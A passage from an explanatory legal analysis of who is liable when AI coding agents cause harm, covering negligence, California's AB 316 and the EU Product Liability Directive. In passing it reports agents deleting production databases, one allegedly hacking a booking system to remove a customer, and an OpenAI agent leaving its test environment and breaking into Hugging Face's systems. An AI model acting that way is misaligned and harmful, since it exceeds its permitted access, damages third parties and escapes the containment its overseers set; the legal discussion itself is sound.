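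The statement doesn't bind any court, but Whittaker, in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*, says courts have widely cited the taskforce's earlier statements on cryptoassets and digital securities. Whittaker advised on the new statement, so he isn't a neutral judge of its importance. However, Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) also predicts that courts will find it persuasive. The statement covers only unintended harm, and only the law of England and Wales.

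The taskforce starts from the fact that an AI system has no *legal personality*. It can't own money or be a defendant, so either a person or company is liable, or nobody is. This limits *vicarious liability*, the rule that an employer must pay for wrongs its employees commit at work. If a human programmer had carelessly dropped the temperature limit, the heating company would be liable even if its managers had done nothing wrong. But an agent can't commit a legal wrong, so the company isn't vicariously liable for the agent's mistake. The warehouse owner has to show that a person, such as the developer who merged the change, was careless, or that the company itself was careless in how it set up the work.

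One exception is a *non-delegable duty*, which a company can't escape by giving the work to someone else. If a hospital's diagnostic tool is defective, the hospital can be liable to an injured patient even if it took every reasonable precaution. It can then ask the tool's developer to contribute. *New tech old law part 2* (Bishop and Richards-Gaskin, 2026) points out that such duties are rare, and most software companies probably don't owe one.

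American courts may instead avoid the problem by asking whether the company authorized what the agent did. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit expects them to do this, and suggests that the agent's permission settings could be evidence of authorization. A company that let its agent merge code unattended would then find it hard to deny that it authorized the merge.

### Three possible defendants

The warehouse owner could sue the heating company, the developer or the vendor of the coding agent, but would need different evidence against each:

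| | Heating company | Developer who merged the change | Vendor of the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty | Likely, since it knew its software controlled boilers | Likely, for fire damage | Uncertain, since the agent can write software for any purpose |
| Breach | Weak safety tests, or too little time for review | Merging safety code unread | Careless testing or weak safeguards |
| Causation | Better checks would have caught the missing limit | Reading the change would have revealed it | A more carefully tested agent would have kept the limit |
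| Loss | Recoverable | Recoverable | Recoverable |

The heating company is the most promising party to sue. According to Whittaker, the taskforce thinks that someone who uses AI carelessly is likely to be liable for foreseeable harm. Using AI also makes little difference to whether someone owes a duty of care. A&O Shearman's *AI liability* gives the example of a radiologist, who owes patients the same duty with or without software that reads scans.

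The developer can also be personally liable, since employees remain responsible for their own carelessness at work. In practice, the owner would normally sue the employer, which has more money and probably insurance. The developer's conduct would still matter, because the employer's vicarious liability depends on it.

The vendor's position is harder to predict. The taskforce thinks the developer of a narrow application may owe a duty if it should have known that errors were likely, harmful and hard for users to detect. It thinks the developer of a general-purpose model is unlikely to be liable for uses that were unforeseeable or insufficiently tested. A coding agent falls somewhere between the two, because it only does coding work but the code might run a discount page or control a boiler. A claim about a safeguard the vendor designed, such as a setting that fails to block deletions, would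 be stronger than a claim about one bad line of code among millions.

The taskforce also suggests that a developer who issues updates to address risks may be more likely to have accepted a duty. A&O Shearman notes that this could discourage helpful updates, but thinks the risks of not issuing them would probably outweigh that disincentive.

American claimants face similar difficulties. The law professor Ryan Calo predicts in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* that courts would make them prove a vendor was careless in its testing, release, monitoring or safeguards. Noema magazine describes the standard more narrowly, saying the claimant must identify a well-established precaution that the developer failed to take and that would have prevented the injury. Asking for confirmation before deleting a database might qualify, but it is harder to name an established precaution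 that stops a model from ever dropping a temperature limit.

### Why "the AI did it" is not a defense

A company might argue that the agent acted on its own and that nobody else should answer for it. Some academics support limiting liability. *Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) observes that many scholars regard AI as uniquely disruptive, and that a common view is that developers and deployers should not be liable.

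In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected the airline's suggestion that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. Jake Moffatt had asked the chatbot about bereavement fares after a death in the family, and it wrongly told him that passengers could claim the discount after buying a ticket. The tribunal held Air Canada responsible for all the information on its website and awarded Moffatt about C$650 in damages.

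The decision doesn't bind other courts, and it applies only partly to agent-written code. Moffatt, a customer, relied on a false statement the airline's chatbot made to him. A checkout that displays a 50 percent discount and then charges full price would be similar. But the heating software made no statement to the warehouse owner, who may not have known it existed. The tribunal could also identify the chatbot's error by comparing its answer with another page on the website, whereas a court would probably need expert evidence on how the heating company should have checked its code. Since Moffatt's claim was against the airline, the case gives little guidance on when a tool's vendor should pay.

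California has made the rule a statute. AB 316 took effect on January 1, 2026, as section 1714.46 of the Civil Code. It applies to anyone who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed the claimant, so it covers the vendor, the heating company and the developer. None of them can argue in defense that the AI "autonomously caused the harm".

Defendants can still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault. For instance, the heating company could argue that the boiler's installer had disabled a safety valve. AB 316 doesn't by itself make anyone liable, because the claimant must still prove every element of negligence.

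The defense that AB 316 forbids may be hard to distinguish from the ones it permits. "The agent did something nobody could have predicted" sounds like the forbidden defense, but it could also be evidence that the harm was unforeseeable. Claimants often have a good answer, because courts generally ask whether the defendant could foresee the kind of harm, not exactly how it happened. For example, any company that makes boiler software can foresee that a bug might start a fire.

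According to Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026), the taskforce similarly considers developers or deployers "highly likely" to be liable for an AI's autonomous acts unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable. After the deletions at Replit, DataTalks.Club and PocketOS, a company would struggle to argue that an agent's deletion of a live database was unforeseeable.

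### When merging unread code is careless

American lawyers often explain breach with the *Hand formula*, which comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A barge had broken loose and sunk while its attendant was away. Judge Learned Hand compared the burden of a precaution, *B*, with the probability of an accident, *P*, multiplied by the loss it would cause, *L*. Failing to take the precaution is careless if:

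*B* < *P* × *L*

Since few precautions work every time, *P* should be the amount by which the precaution reduces the probability. This makes the formula almost the same as the earlier calculation of when human review is worthwhile, except that *L* must include losses to other people.

Suppose that one in 1,000 unread changes to the heating controls causes a fire, that the average fire costs $400,000, and that a review would prevent half of the fires. A review is then worth:

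0.5 × 0.001 × $400,000 = $200

If the review costs $100, skipping it is careless. For a change to the colors on a settings page, the average loss might be $2,000, and the same calculation gives $1. The formula therefore supports a duty to review risky changes, but not a general duty to read every line.

The precaution can also be an automatic check instead of a human reader. A check that blocks any change to the temperature limit might cost a few dollars and work nearly every time. A company with such checks could reasonably argue that reading the code as well would add too little to be worth the cost. A company that neither runs such checks nor reads the code has a much weaker case. Courts rarely have figures this precise, and they usually weigh the same considerations without doing the arithmetic.

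#### If everyone does it

Merging agents' work without a second person's review is already common in public projects, as Amplifying's sample showed. A company could argue that doing what its competitors do can't be careless.

American courts treat common practice as evidence of reasonable care, but not as conclusive proof. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugboats without working radios missed a storm warning and lost the barges they were towing. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but the federal appeals court found these owners at fault, reasoning that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

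Following common practice protects professionals more in England, because courts there ask whether a reasonable body of the profession would have acted the same way. It isn't clear that every software developer would count as a professional for this purpose. A&O Shearman reports that the taskforce also thinks a professional who fails to oversee an AI system's output is likely to be negligent. That could expose a developer who merges whatever the agent produces to liability, but it leaves open whether strong tests and monitoring could count as oversight.

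The standard of care can change in either direction. Frankfurt Kurnit warns that giving agents a lot of autonomy with little oversight may seem reasonable today and negligent later. The taskforce adds that professionals may be liable for *not* using AI when a competent colleague would have. If AI reviewers become good at finding missing safety limits, a company that relies on one tired engineer to find them could be negligent.

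Claimants may also use a company's internal AI policies as evidence of the care it should have taken, according to Corporate Compliance Insights' *Negligence AI can courts keep up*. A policy that promises human review of every change, but isn't followed, could therefore harm the company more in court than a modest policy that is.

### When review would have missed the fault

Even if skipping the review was careless, the warehouse owner must prove that it caused the harm. Courts usually ask whether the harm would have happened *but for* the defendant's carelessness.

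Suppose reviewers catch only 30 percent of faults like the missing temperature limit. A review is still worth 0.3 × 0.001 × $400,000 = $120, more than its $100 cost, so skipping it is careless. But the owner loses the case, because there is a 70 percent chance that the reviewer would have missed the fault and the fire would have happened anyway. If the company skips every review and ten fires follow, reviews would have prevented about three, but none of the ten victims can show that theirs was one of the three. In such cases, negligence law gives the company little reason to pay for a review that is worth its cost.

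The owner's best response is to point to a different precaution, a test that heats a simulated boiler and checks that it shuts off. Code without the limit would almost certainly have failed that test. This response is less useful for a fault like the referral-code error, which tests would probably have missed too.

English courts sometimes relax the but-for test. In *Fairchild v. Glenhaven* (2002), claimants could succeed by showing that a defendant had materially increased the risk of injury, because scientists could not establish what had caused it. Courts haven't extended that approach beyond personal injury. They can also hold a party liable for materially contributing to harm that several wrongdoers caused together. Bishop and Richards-Gaskin give the taskforce's example of two waste plants, one run by people and the other by AI. Each carelessly discharges the same amount into a river,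 and neither amount is harmful alone, but together they exceed a safe level. This rule helps only when more than one party was careless, so it wouldn't help the owner show that a single skipped review mattered.

Software failures do leave better evidence than many accidents. The faulty line usually remains in the codebase's history, along with the time of the merge and the account that approved it. This can show that the model dropped the limit, even if nobody knows why. The taskforce suggests that experts could run simulations with different inputs or safeguards, and that courts could draw conclusions against a defendant that failed to keep records. A company that deletes its agents' logs may therefore weaken its own case.

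Under the English rule of *contributory negligence*, a court can reduce damages if the claimant was partly at fault, for example by ignoring a tool's warnings or failing to step in when errors first appeared. A company that sued its vendor over a deleted database might recover less if it had never tested its backups.

### A lost day of sales

Now suppose that the online shop rents its checkout from a software company, and an agent's faulty update takes the checkout down for a day. The shop would normally have sold $30,000 worth of goods. Customers who would have spent $10,000 come back the next day, and the shop keeps 40 percent of each sale after paying for the goods. Its loss is therefore:

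($30,000 − $10,000) × 0.4 = $8,000

The shop's courier also loses $500 in delivery fees. Nobody is hurt and no property is damaged, so the shop and the courier have both suffered *pure economic loss*. Courts often refuse to compensate this kind of loss in negligence cases, however careless the defendant was.

In the English case of *Spartan Steel v. Martin* (1973), contractors carelessly cut a power cable, and a factory had to stop work. The court compensated the factory for the metal that spoiled in its furnace and the profit it would have made on that metal, but not for the profit on further batches it could have made while the power was off. The losses from the checkout's outage resemble the lost profit on those further batches. Courts are less settled on whether deleting a customer's data counts as property damage.

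One reason for the rule is that a single mistake can cost a vast number of people money. The outage might affect 10,000 shops, each with its own couriers and suppliers. Another reason is that businesses can protect themselves through contracts and insurance, though this is less convincing for a small shop that had to accept the software company's standard terms.

The shop can sue for breach of contract, but the terms probably exclude lost profits or cap them at a small sum. If it sues in negligence instead, many American courts will apply the *economic loss rule*, which stops a party from recovering in negligence what is really a contractual loss. English courts generally require a "special relationship" in which the defendant took responsibility for the claimant's finances, according to Bristows' *Can AI be sued*. Such a relationship usually, though not always, involves a contract, as Pinsent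 Masons' *Liabilities arising from use of AI explored by UK experts* notes. The courier has neither a contract nor a special relationship with the software company, so it will almost certainly recover nothing.

#### Delta v. CrowdStrike

Delta Air Lines is suing the security company CrowdStrike in Georgia, in a case that is testing ways around the economic loss rule. In July 2024, CrowdStrike released an update that disabled more than eight million Windows devices. Delta canceled 7,000 flights and claims to have lost over $500 million. The case doesn't involve AI, but a faulty update from a coding agent could raise the same questions.

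In a ruling on May 16, 2025, Judge Kelly Lee Ellerbe was not persuaded by Delta's general arguments against applying the economic loss rule, noting that two sophisticated companies could have agreed to avoid it. But the judge allowed Delta to try to prove gross negligence and *computer trespass*, which means using someone's computer without permission. Delta alleges that CrowdStrike installed the update although Delta had opted out of automatic updates. The trespass claim concerns lack of permission rather than poor service, so it gives Delta a possible basis for liability outside the contract.

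News reports differed on which side the ruling favored. Reuters' *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* (2025) emphasized how much of the case survived, while Transportation Today's *Georgia judge dismantles most of Delta's $500M lawsuit against CrowdStrike* emphasized the fraud claims that Delta lost. At this stage, a Georgia judge can dismiss a claim only if it is certain to fail, so the ruling doesn't show that Delta's remaining claims are strong.

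Delta has good arguments on breach and causation. It contends that the update would have crashed any computer CrowdStrike tested it on, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *One year after travel meltdown Delta CrowdStrike dispute far from over* (2025). If so, testing the update on one computer would have prevented an enormous loss. Delta took five days to recover, while American and United were nearly back to normal within three. CrowdStrike blames Delta's aging systems for the slow recovery.

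The amount at stake depends largely on the contract. CrowdStrike's lawyer expects it to limit any damages to less than $10 million, under 2 percent of what Delta says it lost. The companies had until the fall of 2026 to finish exchanging evidence. CrowdStrike's *Commitments and Contingencies*, a note in its financial filings, still listed the lawsuit in mid-2026, and Delta had yet to prove either claim at trial.

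### When an agent harms a stranger

An agent can also harm someone who has no connection with the company running it. In a minor case that Axios describes, an Australian user asked an agent for a place in a full fitness class, and the agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed another customer. The user had at least asked for the place, though not for the agent to hack the system or remove anyone.

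A more serious case became public in July 2026. During a security test, an OpenAI agent left its test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. No one had told it to, according to Penningtons Manches Cooper's *AI liability enters the real world*. OpenAI had both developed the agent and run the test, so no separate customer could share the blame.

Lawyers disagree about what the taskforce's statement implies for such cases. Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* concludes that the more a system can do without people, the more likely its developer is to be liable. A&O Shearman notes that the taskforce concedes courts may struggle to hold AI providers liable for highly autonomous systems unless the law develops. These views are compatible if the harm is foreseeable. A company that tests an agent's hacking ability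 can foresee that the agent might attack an outsider if its containment fails, so the main question would be whether the containment was reasonable.

Hugging Face could still have trouble recovering the cost of investigating a break-in and rebuilding its systems, because a court might call that pure economic loss. A computer-trespass claim might avoid the problem, as Delta hopes, but Judge Ellerbe let Delta's claim proceed because it alleged that CrowdStrike *knowingly* gained access. If an agent breaks in without instructions, there may be no person who knew. California's ban on blaming the AI wouldn't help, because it removes a defense but doesn't establish that anyone knew.

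Public authorities may act before any private claim reaches a court. More than a dozen state attorneys general have asked OpenAI to preserve documents about the incident, and they can rely on consumer-protection, privacy and computer-crime laws instead of negligence.

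## When a maker is liable for a defective product without fault

*Strict liability* makes the maker of a defective product pay for the harm it causes, even if the maker took every reasonable precaution. In the boiler example, the warehouse owner had to prove that someone was careless, and could lose if a review would probably have missed the fault. Suppose the fire also damages a family's home. Under strict liability, the family has to prove that the heating software was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused it. They don't have to show that anyone should have read the agent's change, or that reading it would have prevented the fire.

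The European Union is about to apply this rule to software. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) covers products that reach the market after December 8, 2026. The original text covered only products released after December 9, and the Official Journal of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) corrected the date to include that day. Older products stay under a 1985 directive, which left it unclear whether software was a product.

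### Who counts as the manufacturer

The new Directive lists software among the products it covers. According to its recitals, the opening paragraphs that explain how to read the rules, software is a product whether it runs on a customer's device, in the cloud or as an online subscription (European Parliament and Council, *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2024, the text as adopted before the law received its number). The recitals treat "mere source code" as information rather than a product. Printing faulty boiler code in a textbook therefore does not make the textbook a defective product, though a boiler program that runs the same code can be one.

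A manufacturer is anyone who develops a product, has someone else make it, or sells it under their own name. The heating company is the manufacturer of its software even if an agent wrote every line. If a manufacturer is based outside the EU, the injured person can also claim from the importer or the manufacturer's authorized representative. Anyone who substantially modifies another company's product and puts it back on the market counts as a manufacturer too.

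These rules apply to very small businesses. Januschewsky (2026), an Austrian communications specialist, builds his own tools with Claude Code and is about to release an app to testers. In *Neue Produkthaftung*, he argues that the Directive matters more to small businesses that make software than the EU's AI Act does. He is less worried about the tools only he uses, because he doesn't place them on the market.

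That may be too optimistic for tools that a business uses in its work. The Directive's definition of a manufacturer includes someone who develops a product "for their own use", and the rules also cover products that a business puts into service without selling them. If a gym had an agent write the software that controls its sauna, and the sauna burned a member, the gym could be liable as the manufacturer.

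### When software is defective

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that "a person is entitled to expect" or that the law requires. Courts ask what the public at large can expect, so one customer's unusually high expectations don't count. They judge safety rather than usefulness, so a checkout that rejects the discount code "spring10" has a bug but isn't defective in this sense.

A court must consider foreseeable uses of the product, including somewhat careless ones, and how other connected products will affect it. It must also consider cybersecurity requirements and any ability the product has to learn after release. A warning can't make an unsafe product safe, so a notice that "AI-written software may contain errors" would not protect the heating company. But releasing a better version later doesn't prove that the earlier one was defective.

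The 1985 rules were written for products that leave their maker's control when they go on sale, but a software company can keep changing its product for years. Under the new Directive, a manufacturer that can still send updates remains in control and is liable for defects that its updates introduce. It can also be liable for failing to supply a security update that the product needs to stay safe. It isn't liable for harm that results from the owner not installing an update it supplied.

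### Evidence and presumptions

An injured person rarely knows how a company built its software. Once the claimant has presented enough evidence to make the claim plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence it holds, as far as is necessary and proportionate. The company may also have to create new documents by compiling existing information. For a code change made by an agent, the relevant evidence could include the ticket, the agent's command log, the test results and the record of who approved the merge. The court can take steps to protect trade secrets.

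The Directive also lets claimants prove one fact and have the court presume another:

| What the claimant shows | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The company failed to disclose relevant evidence as ordered | The product was defective |
| The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | The product was defective |
| An obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage | The product was defective |
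| The product was defective, and this damage is typical of the defect | The defect caused the damage |
| Proof is excessively difficult, but a defect or causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link or both |

The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions. The first applies only to evidence the company has, so a company that never logged its agents' work has no logs to withhold. But the second applies if the law requires the product to record its own operation and the product doesn't.

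The last presumption mainly helps people harmed by complex products, such as those containing AI. The claimant doesn't have to explain how the AI system works. But when an agent only wrote the code, the finished product may contain just ordinary code that an expert can read and test. A court might then decide that a missing temperature limit is not excessively difficult to prove, even if no one can explain why the model removed it.

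### Defenses and time limits

A company can be liable for a defective product even if it worked carefully. It can escape liability by proving that it never put the product on the market or into service, or that a legal requirement caused the defect. It can also escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after release, unless software under its control caused the defect.

The *development-risk defense* applies if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available. Courts judge this by the most advanced knowledge available, not by what the company knew. An ordinary bug that a test would have exposed doesn't qualify, and as AI reviewers improve, even fewer bugs should. *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025) reports that Finland's draft law omits this defense,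 while Germany, the Netherlands and several other countries keep it.

If a hacker exploits a defect, the company still owes full compensation. A court can reduce the amount if the injured person was at fault. A contract can't limit the company's liability to the injured person, and national law can't cap it, so the disclaimers and fee-based caps in vendors' terms wouldn't affect the family's claim.

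The family has three years to sue from when they knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and who was liable. The right to compensation normally ends ten years after the product reached the market, or after 25 years if the injury was slow to appear. A substantial modification starts a new ten-year period.

### What the Directive leaves out

Only people, not companies, can claim under the Directive. It covers death, injury (including medically recognized psychological harm), damage to property, and loss or corruption of data. It excludes pure economic loss and damage to the defective product itself or to property used only for professional purposes. Januschewsky notes that the old €500 deductible for property damage is gone.

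People can claim for property they use both privately and for work, but not for data they use both ways. If a defective charger burns a laptop that a freelancer uses for work and family photos, the freelancer can claim for the laptop but not for any files used for work, even if they were also used privately. The European Parliament and Council say they excluded such data because of the risk of too many lawsuits.

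Most of the losses in the earlier examples therefore fall outside the Directive. The warehouse owner can't use it to recover the value of commercial stock, nor can the shop use it to recover a day of lost sales. The Directive also wouldn't have covered the business databases that agents deleted at PocketOS and DataTalks.Club. According to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), companies that sell AI agents under their own brand will likewise be liable without fault for harm to people but not for money an agent loses.

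### A photo archive that an update destroys

*Wist een software-update je foto's?* (Welingelichte Kringen, 2026), a Dutch news article about the new rules, includes the example of an app that wipes a user's photo library. Suppose a company launches a photo app in January 2027, and a customer uses it to store 20 years of family pictures. In June, an agent writes an update to remove duplicates. The update compares only file names, and cameras reuse names like "IMG_0001", so it deletes thousands of photos that were not duplicates. The tests had passed, and a developer had approved the change.

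The customer has a strong claim. Deleting photos that the customer wanted to keep is an obvious malfunction, so the court would probably presume a defect. The company can't argue that the app was sound in January, because it controlled the June update. The passing tests are no defense either.

The amount of compensation is less certain. If a recovery service can restore the photos for €900, the company owes €900. If the customer can download them again for free, the deletion may have caused no financial loss. If nobody can recover them, there is no recovery cost to claim, and family photos have no obvious market price. Compensation for distress depends on national law, so a customer who loses the photos forever could receive less than one who pays to have them restored.

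The company might argue that the customer should have kept a backup, and a court could reduce the compensation for that reason. The customer could reasonably answer that they bought the app to keep their photos safe. Work use could be a harder problem, because if the customer sometimes sells pictures, the court would have to decide whether to exclude only those pictures or the whole archive, and the Directive has no rule on which.

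The app's launch date also matters. If it came out in 2024, the company could argue that the 1985 rules still apply. The customer could answer that the update is itself software that reached the market in 2027, or that it changed the app so substantially that the law should treat the app as a new product. Removing duplicates may be too routine to count as a substantial change. Most apps in use today came out before December 2026, so courts may face this question for years.

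### A volunteer's patch in a paid product

Suppose volunteers maintain a free software library that reads temperature sensors. One of them merges a coding agent's patch, which makes the library misread high temperatures. A company builds the library into a smart heater and sells it for €80. The heater burns a child.

The volunteers are not liable under the Directive because it doesn't cover free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. Contributing code or posting it in a public repository doesn't by itself make the activity commercial. The heater company is liable for the defective library because it built the library into its product. It would also be liable if its own coding agent had chosen the library without human approval.

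The Directive gives the heater company no right to recover the money from the volunteers. Other claims, such as negligence, remain possible under national law.

The exemption ends when the volunteers supply the library for a price, or in exchange for personal data that they use for more than improving the library's security or compatibility. heise's *Software providers beware* reports that the exemption's scope is still being discussed, and Januschewsky doubts that it would cover a free tool on his company's website.

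If a two-person business had sold the library to the heater company, the child's family could claim from either company. They could agree in advance that the heater company would bear the cost, and the Directive specifically protects such agreements for small software makers. Germany's and Slovakia's draft laws left that rule out, according to Freeman and colleagues. The German government considered the rule unnecessary because contract law already allows these agreements.

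### Is the agent a component or a tool?

If the photo app's maker goes bankrupt, the customer may want to sue the vendor of the coding agent. The manufacturer of a defective component is liable alongside the manufacturer of the finished product. The vendor's liability therefore depends partly on whether its agent is a component of the app or a tool for making it.

The Directive defines a component as an item "integrated into, or inter-connected with" a product. On one view, the agent is a tool because it wrote the update but did not become part of the app, just as a drill doesn't become part of a table. The app company also chose the task, tested the result and released it.

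The customer could instead focus on the code, an intangible item inside the app that the vendor's model generated. A contractor who delivered the same code as a finished module would probably count as a component manufacturer. The customer could argue that a vendor whose agent does a contractor's work should be treated the same way.

The tool view fits the text better. The vendor supplies a general service without deciding what goes into the app, and the recitals exclude "services as such" unless a product depends on them to work. But the definition of a component is broad, and courts have yet to apply the new rules. The answer changes what the customer has to prove:

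| | The agent's code is a component | The agent is a tool |
|---|---|---|
| What must be defective | The code, which made the app unsafe | The agent itself |
| Main evidence | The deleted photos and the update | The agent's behavior and safeguards |
| Vendor's best defense | The app's design or the company's instructions caused the defect | People should expect an agent to make some mistakes |

If the code is a component, the vendor's liability could depend on how the ticket was worded. The vendor would have a defense if the app company wrote "delete photos with the same file name", because the agent followed the company's instructions, but not if the company wrote "delete exact copies".

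The vendor could be liable even if the agent is a tool, because the agent is also a product. The Directive protects anyone a defective product harms, including people who never bought it. If a faulty wrench leaves a car's wheel loose, an injured passenger can claim from the wrench's maker. The photo customer would have to show that the agent was less safe than the public can expect. One bad update probably wouldn't be enough, but an agent that deleted data despite its own "never delete" setting would be easier to call defective.

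In that case, the app company's careless approval would not reduce what the vendor owes the customer, because a third party's mistake doesn't reduce liability under the Directive. The vendor could still argue that the approval, not the agent, caused the harm.

The agent is much more clearly a component if the product uses it while running. An example is an assistant in the photo app, built on the vendor's model, that sorts and deletes pictures when the customer asks. An agent that monitors and repairs the live app is harder to classify, because it is connected to the running product like a component but does the work of a maintenance engineer. Companies that let agents act on production systems may therefore be strengthening the case for holding their vendors liable.

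If both companies are liable, the customer can collect the full amount from either. National law and the contract between the companies then determine how they share it, so the vendor's liability cap could leave the app company paying most of it.

### Which countries have adopted the rules

An EU directive sets goals that each member country must meet by passing its own law, in this case by December 9, 2026. By late summer, three countries had finished and twelve had drafts, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Germany has since passed its law, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). The vote took place on October 8, according to Hausding's *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), and Januschewsky reports that the law was officially published on October 27. The Swedish bill, described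 in Sveriges riksdag's *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag* (2026), would take effect three weeks after the deadline.

| Country | Latest reported status |
|---|---|
| Hungary | Adopted December 2025 |
| Lithuania | Adopted June 2026 |
| Croatia | Adopted July 2026 |
| Germany | Passed and published October 2026 |
| Sweden | Committee approval in November 2026, with a proposed start on January 1, 2027 |
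| Austria | No government bill in parliament by December 4, 2026 |
| Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain | No known public progress by late summer 2026 |

Northern Ireland must also adopt the rules, according to CMS's *Transposition Time*. If a country is late in adopting them, a consumer generally can't rely on the Directive directly against a company, although courts must interpret existing law to match it as far as they can. If the photo app's update had caused the damage in January 2027 and Austria still had no new law, customers in Munich and Vienna could have had different rights.

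Some differences between national laws will remain after every country has implemented the Directive. Reed Smith notes that Finland and Sweden propose an easier test than "excessive difficulties" for the last presumption. The Directive doesn't clearly allow this, so courts may have to decide whether the easier test is valid.

### Security flaws and the withdrawn AI directive

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act gives manufacturers separate duties to deal with security flaws in digital products. Its reporting rules took effect on September 11, 2026, according to the European Commission's *Safer and more secure digital products* (2026). The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026) reports that a manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw, and a full notification within 72 hours.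 A final report is due within 14 days after a fix or workaround is available. Severe security incidents have the same first two deadlines, but the final report is due within a month.

If an agent's patch lets strangers open customers' photo albums, the company has 24 hours after learning of an attack to send the warning, and 72 hours after learning of it to send the full notification. A company whose engineers have never read the code may struggle to explain the flaw in that time.

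Prighter's *Recital 31* shows that the Act's drafters expected that a manufacturer could be liable under the product rules if a missing security update caused damage. A breach of the Act's safety requirements could also lead a court to presume that the product was defective. But if strangers only looked at the albums, the customers would have to rely on privacy law, because the product rules cover destroyed data but not leaked data.

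The European Commission proposed another law, the AI Liability Directive, in 2022 to help people who have to prove fault when an AI system harms them, but withdrew it in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law. In October 2026, members of the European Parliament argued about reviving it. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that Socialists and Greens wanted AI companies to be liable for harm as other manufacturers are. One Green member compared harmful AI to an exploding phone charger. A center-right member, Arba Kokalari, replied that the AI Act was enough. The charger comparison fits the new product rules, which already cover AI systems that injure people. The withdrawn directive would have mattered more for claims outside those rules, such as discrimination by an AI system.

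### Whether software is a product in the United States

Americans can also sue over defective products without proving fault, but state law governs most claims, and courts disagree about whether software is a product. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, defines products mainly as tangible property but can include other things distributed and used similarly. Software inside a car or boiler is easier to classify because the car or boiler is clearly a product, while a standalone app looks more like a service or a collection of information.

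Courts are reluctant to apply strict liability to information because it could discourage people from publishing ideas. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people became seriously ill after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms. A federal appeals court held that the book's contents were not a product, but suggested that software might be one if it fails to do what it was designed to do. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a case brought after a teenager's death, a federal judge in Florida allowed product claims over a chatbot app to the extent that they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas it expressed. By that reasoning, the code that deletes the photos would be easier to treat as a product than a chatbot's advice.

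Even if the photo app is a product, the customer may still have to prove something close to carelessness. American law distinguishes *manufacturing defects*, where an item departs from its intended design, from *design defects*, where the design itself is unsafe. A maker is strictly liable for a manufacturing defect, but for a design defect many states require the customer to prove that a reasonable alternative design would have been safer. A bug resembles a manufacturing defect in that nobody intended it, but every copy has it, as with a design defect.

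Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025 to settle part of this dispute. Their bill would classify AI systems as products and let people sue over unsafe designs and missing warnings. It would matter most for the coding agent itself, since an ordinary photo app written by an agent might not count as an AI system.

### The case for and against strict liability

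The main argument for strict liability is that the maker is in the best position to prevent the harm. In the boiler example, negligence law gave the company little reason to pay for a $100 review, even though the review was worth more than that. If the company must pay for every fire, each unreviewed change costs it an average of $400 in compensation, and a review reduces that to $280. The company will then pay for the review, and no court has to decide what a careful company would do.

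Makers can also spread losses that would be serious for one customer. If the photo app has two million users, and one in 100,000 loses photos that cost €900 to restore, the company pays:

20 × €900 = €18,000

That is less than one cent per user. These figures suit a company with many customers and small losses. A startup with 500 customers can't spread the cost of a house fire this way and would need insurance. Insurers may charge a high premium or refuse coverage if they can't estimate how often agent-written code causes harm.

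Critics also object that nobody knows what counts as a defect in software. All large programs have bugs, and some security flaws take experts years to find. The objection is serious for security flaws but weaker for many of the worst failures. A court can see that a photo app that deletes users' photos is defective without a general definition of a software defect. The uncertainty is a better argument against extending strict liability to pure economic loss, where one brief outage could cost thousands of businesses money.

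Open-source work may suffer even though the Directive exempts volunteers. A company that is liable for every open-source library in its product may ask the volunteers for tests and documents that they have no time to produce. It might instead have an agent write a replacement, but it would then be liable for code that far fewer people have used or checked.
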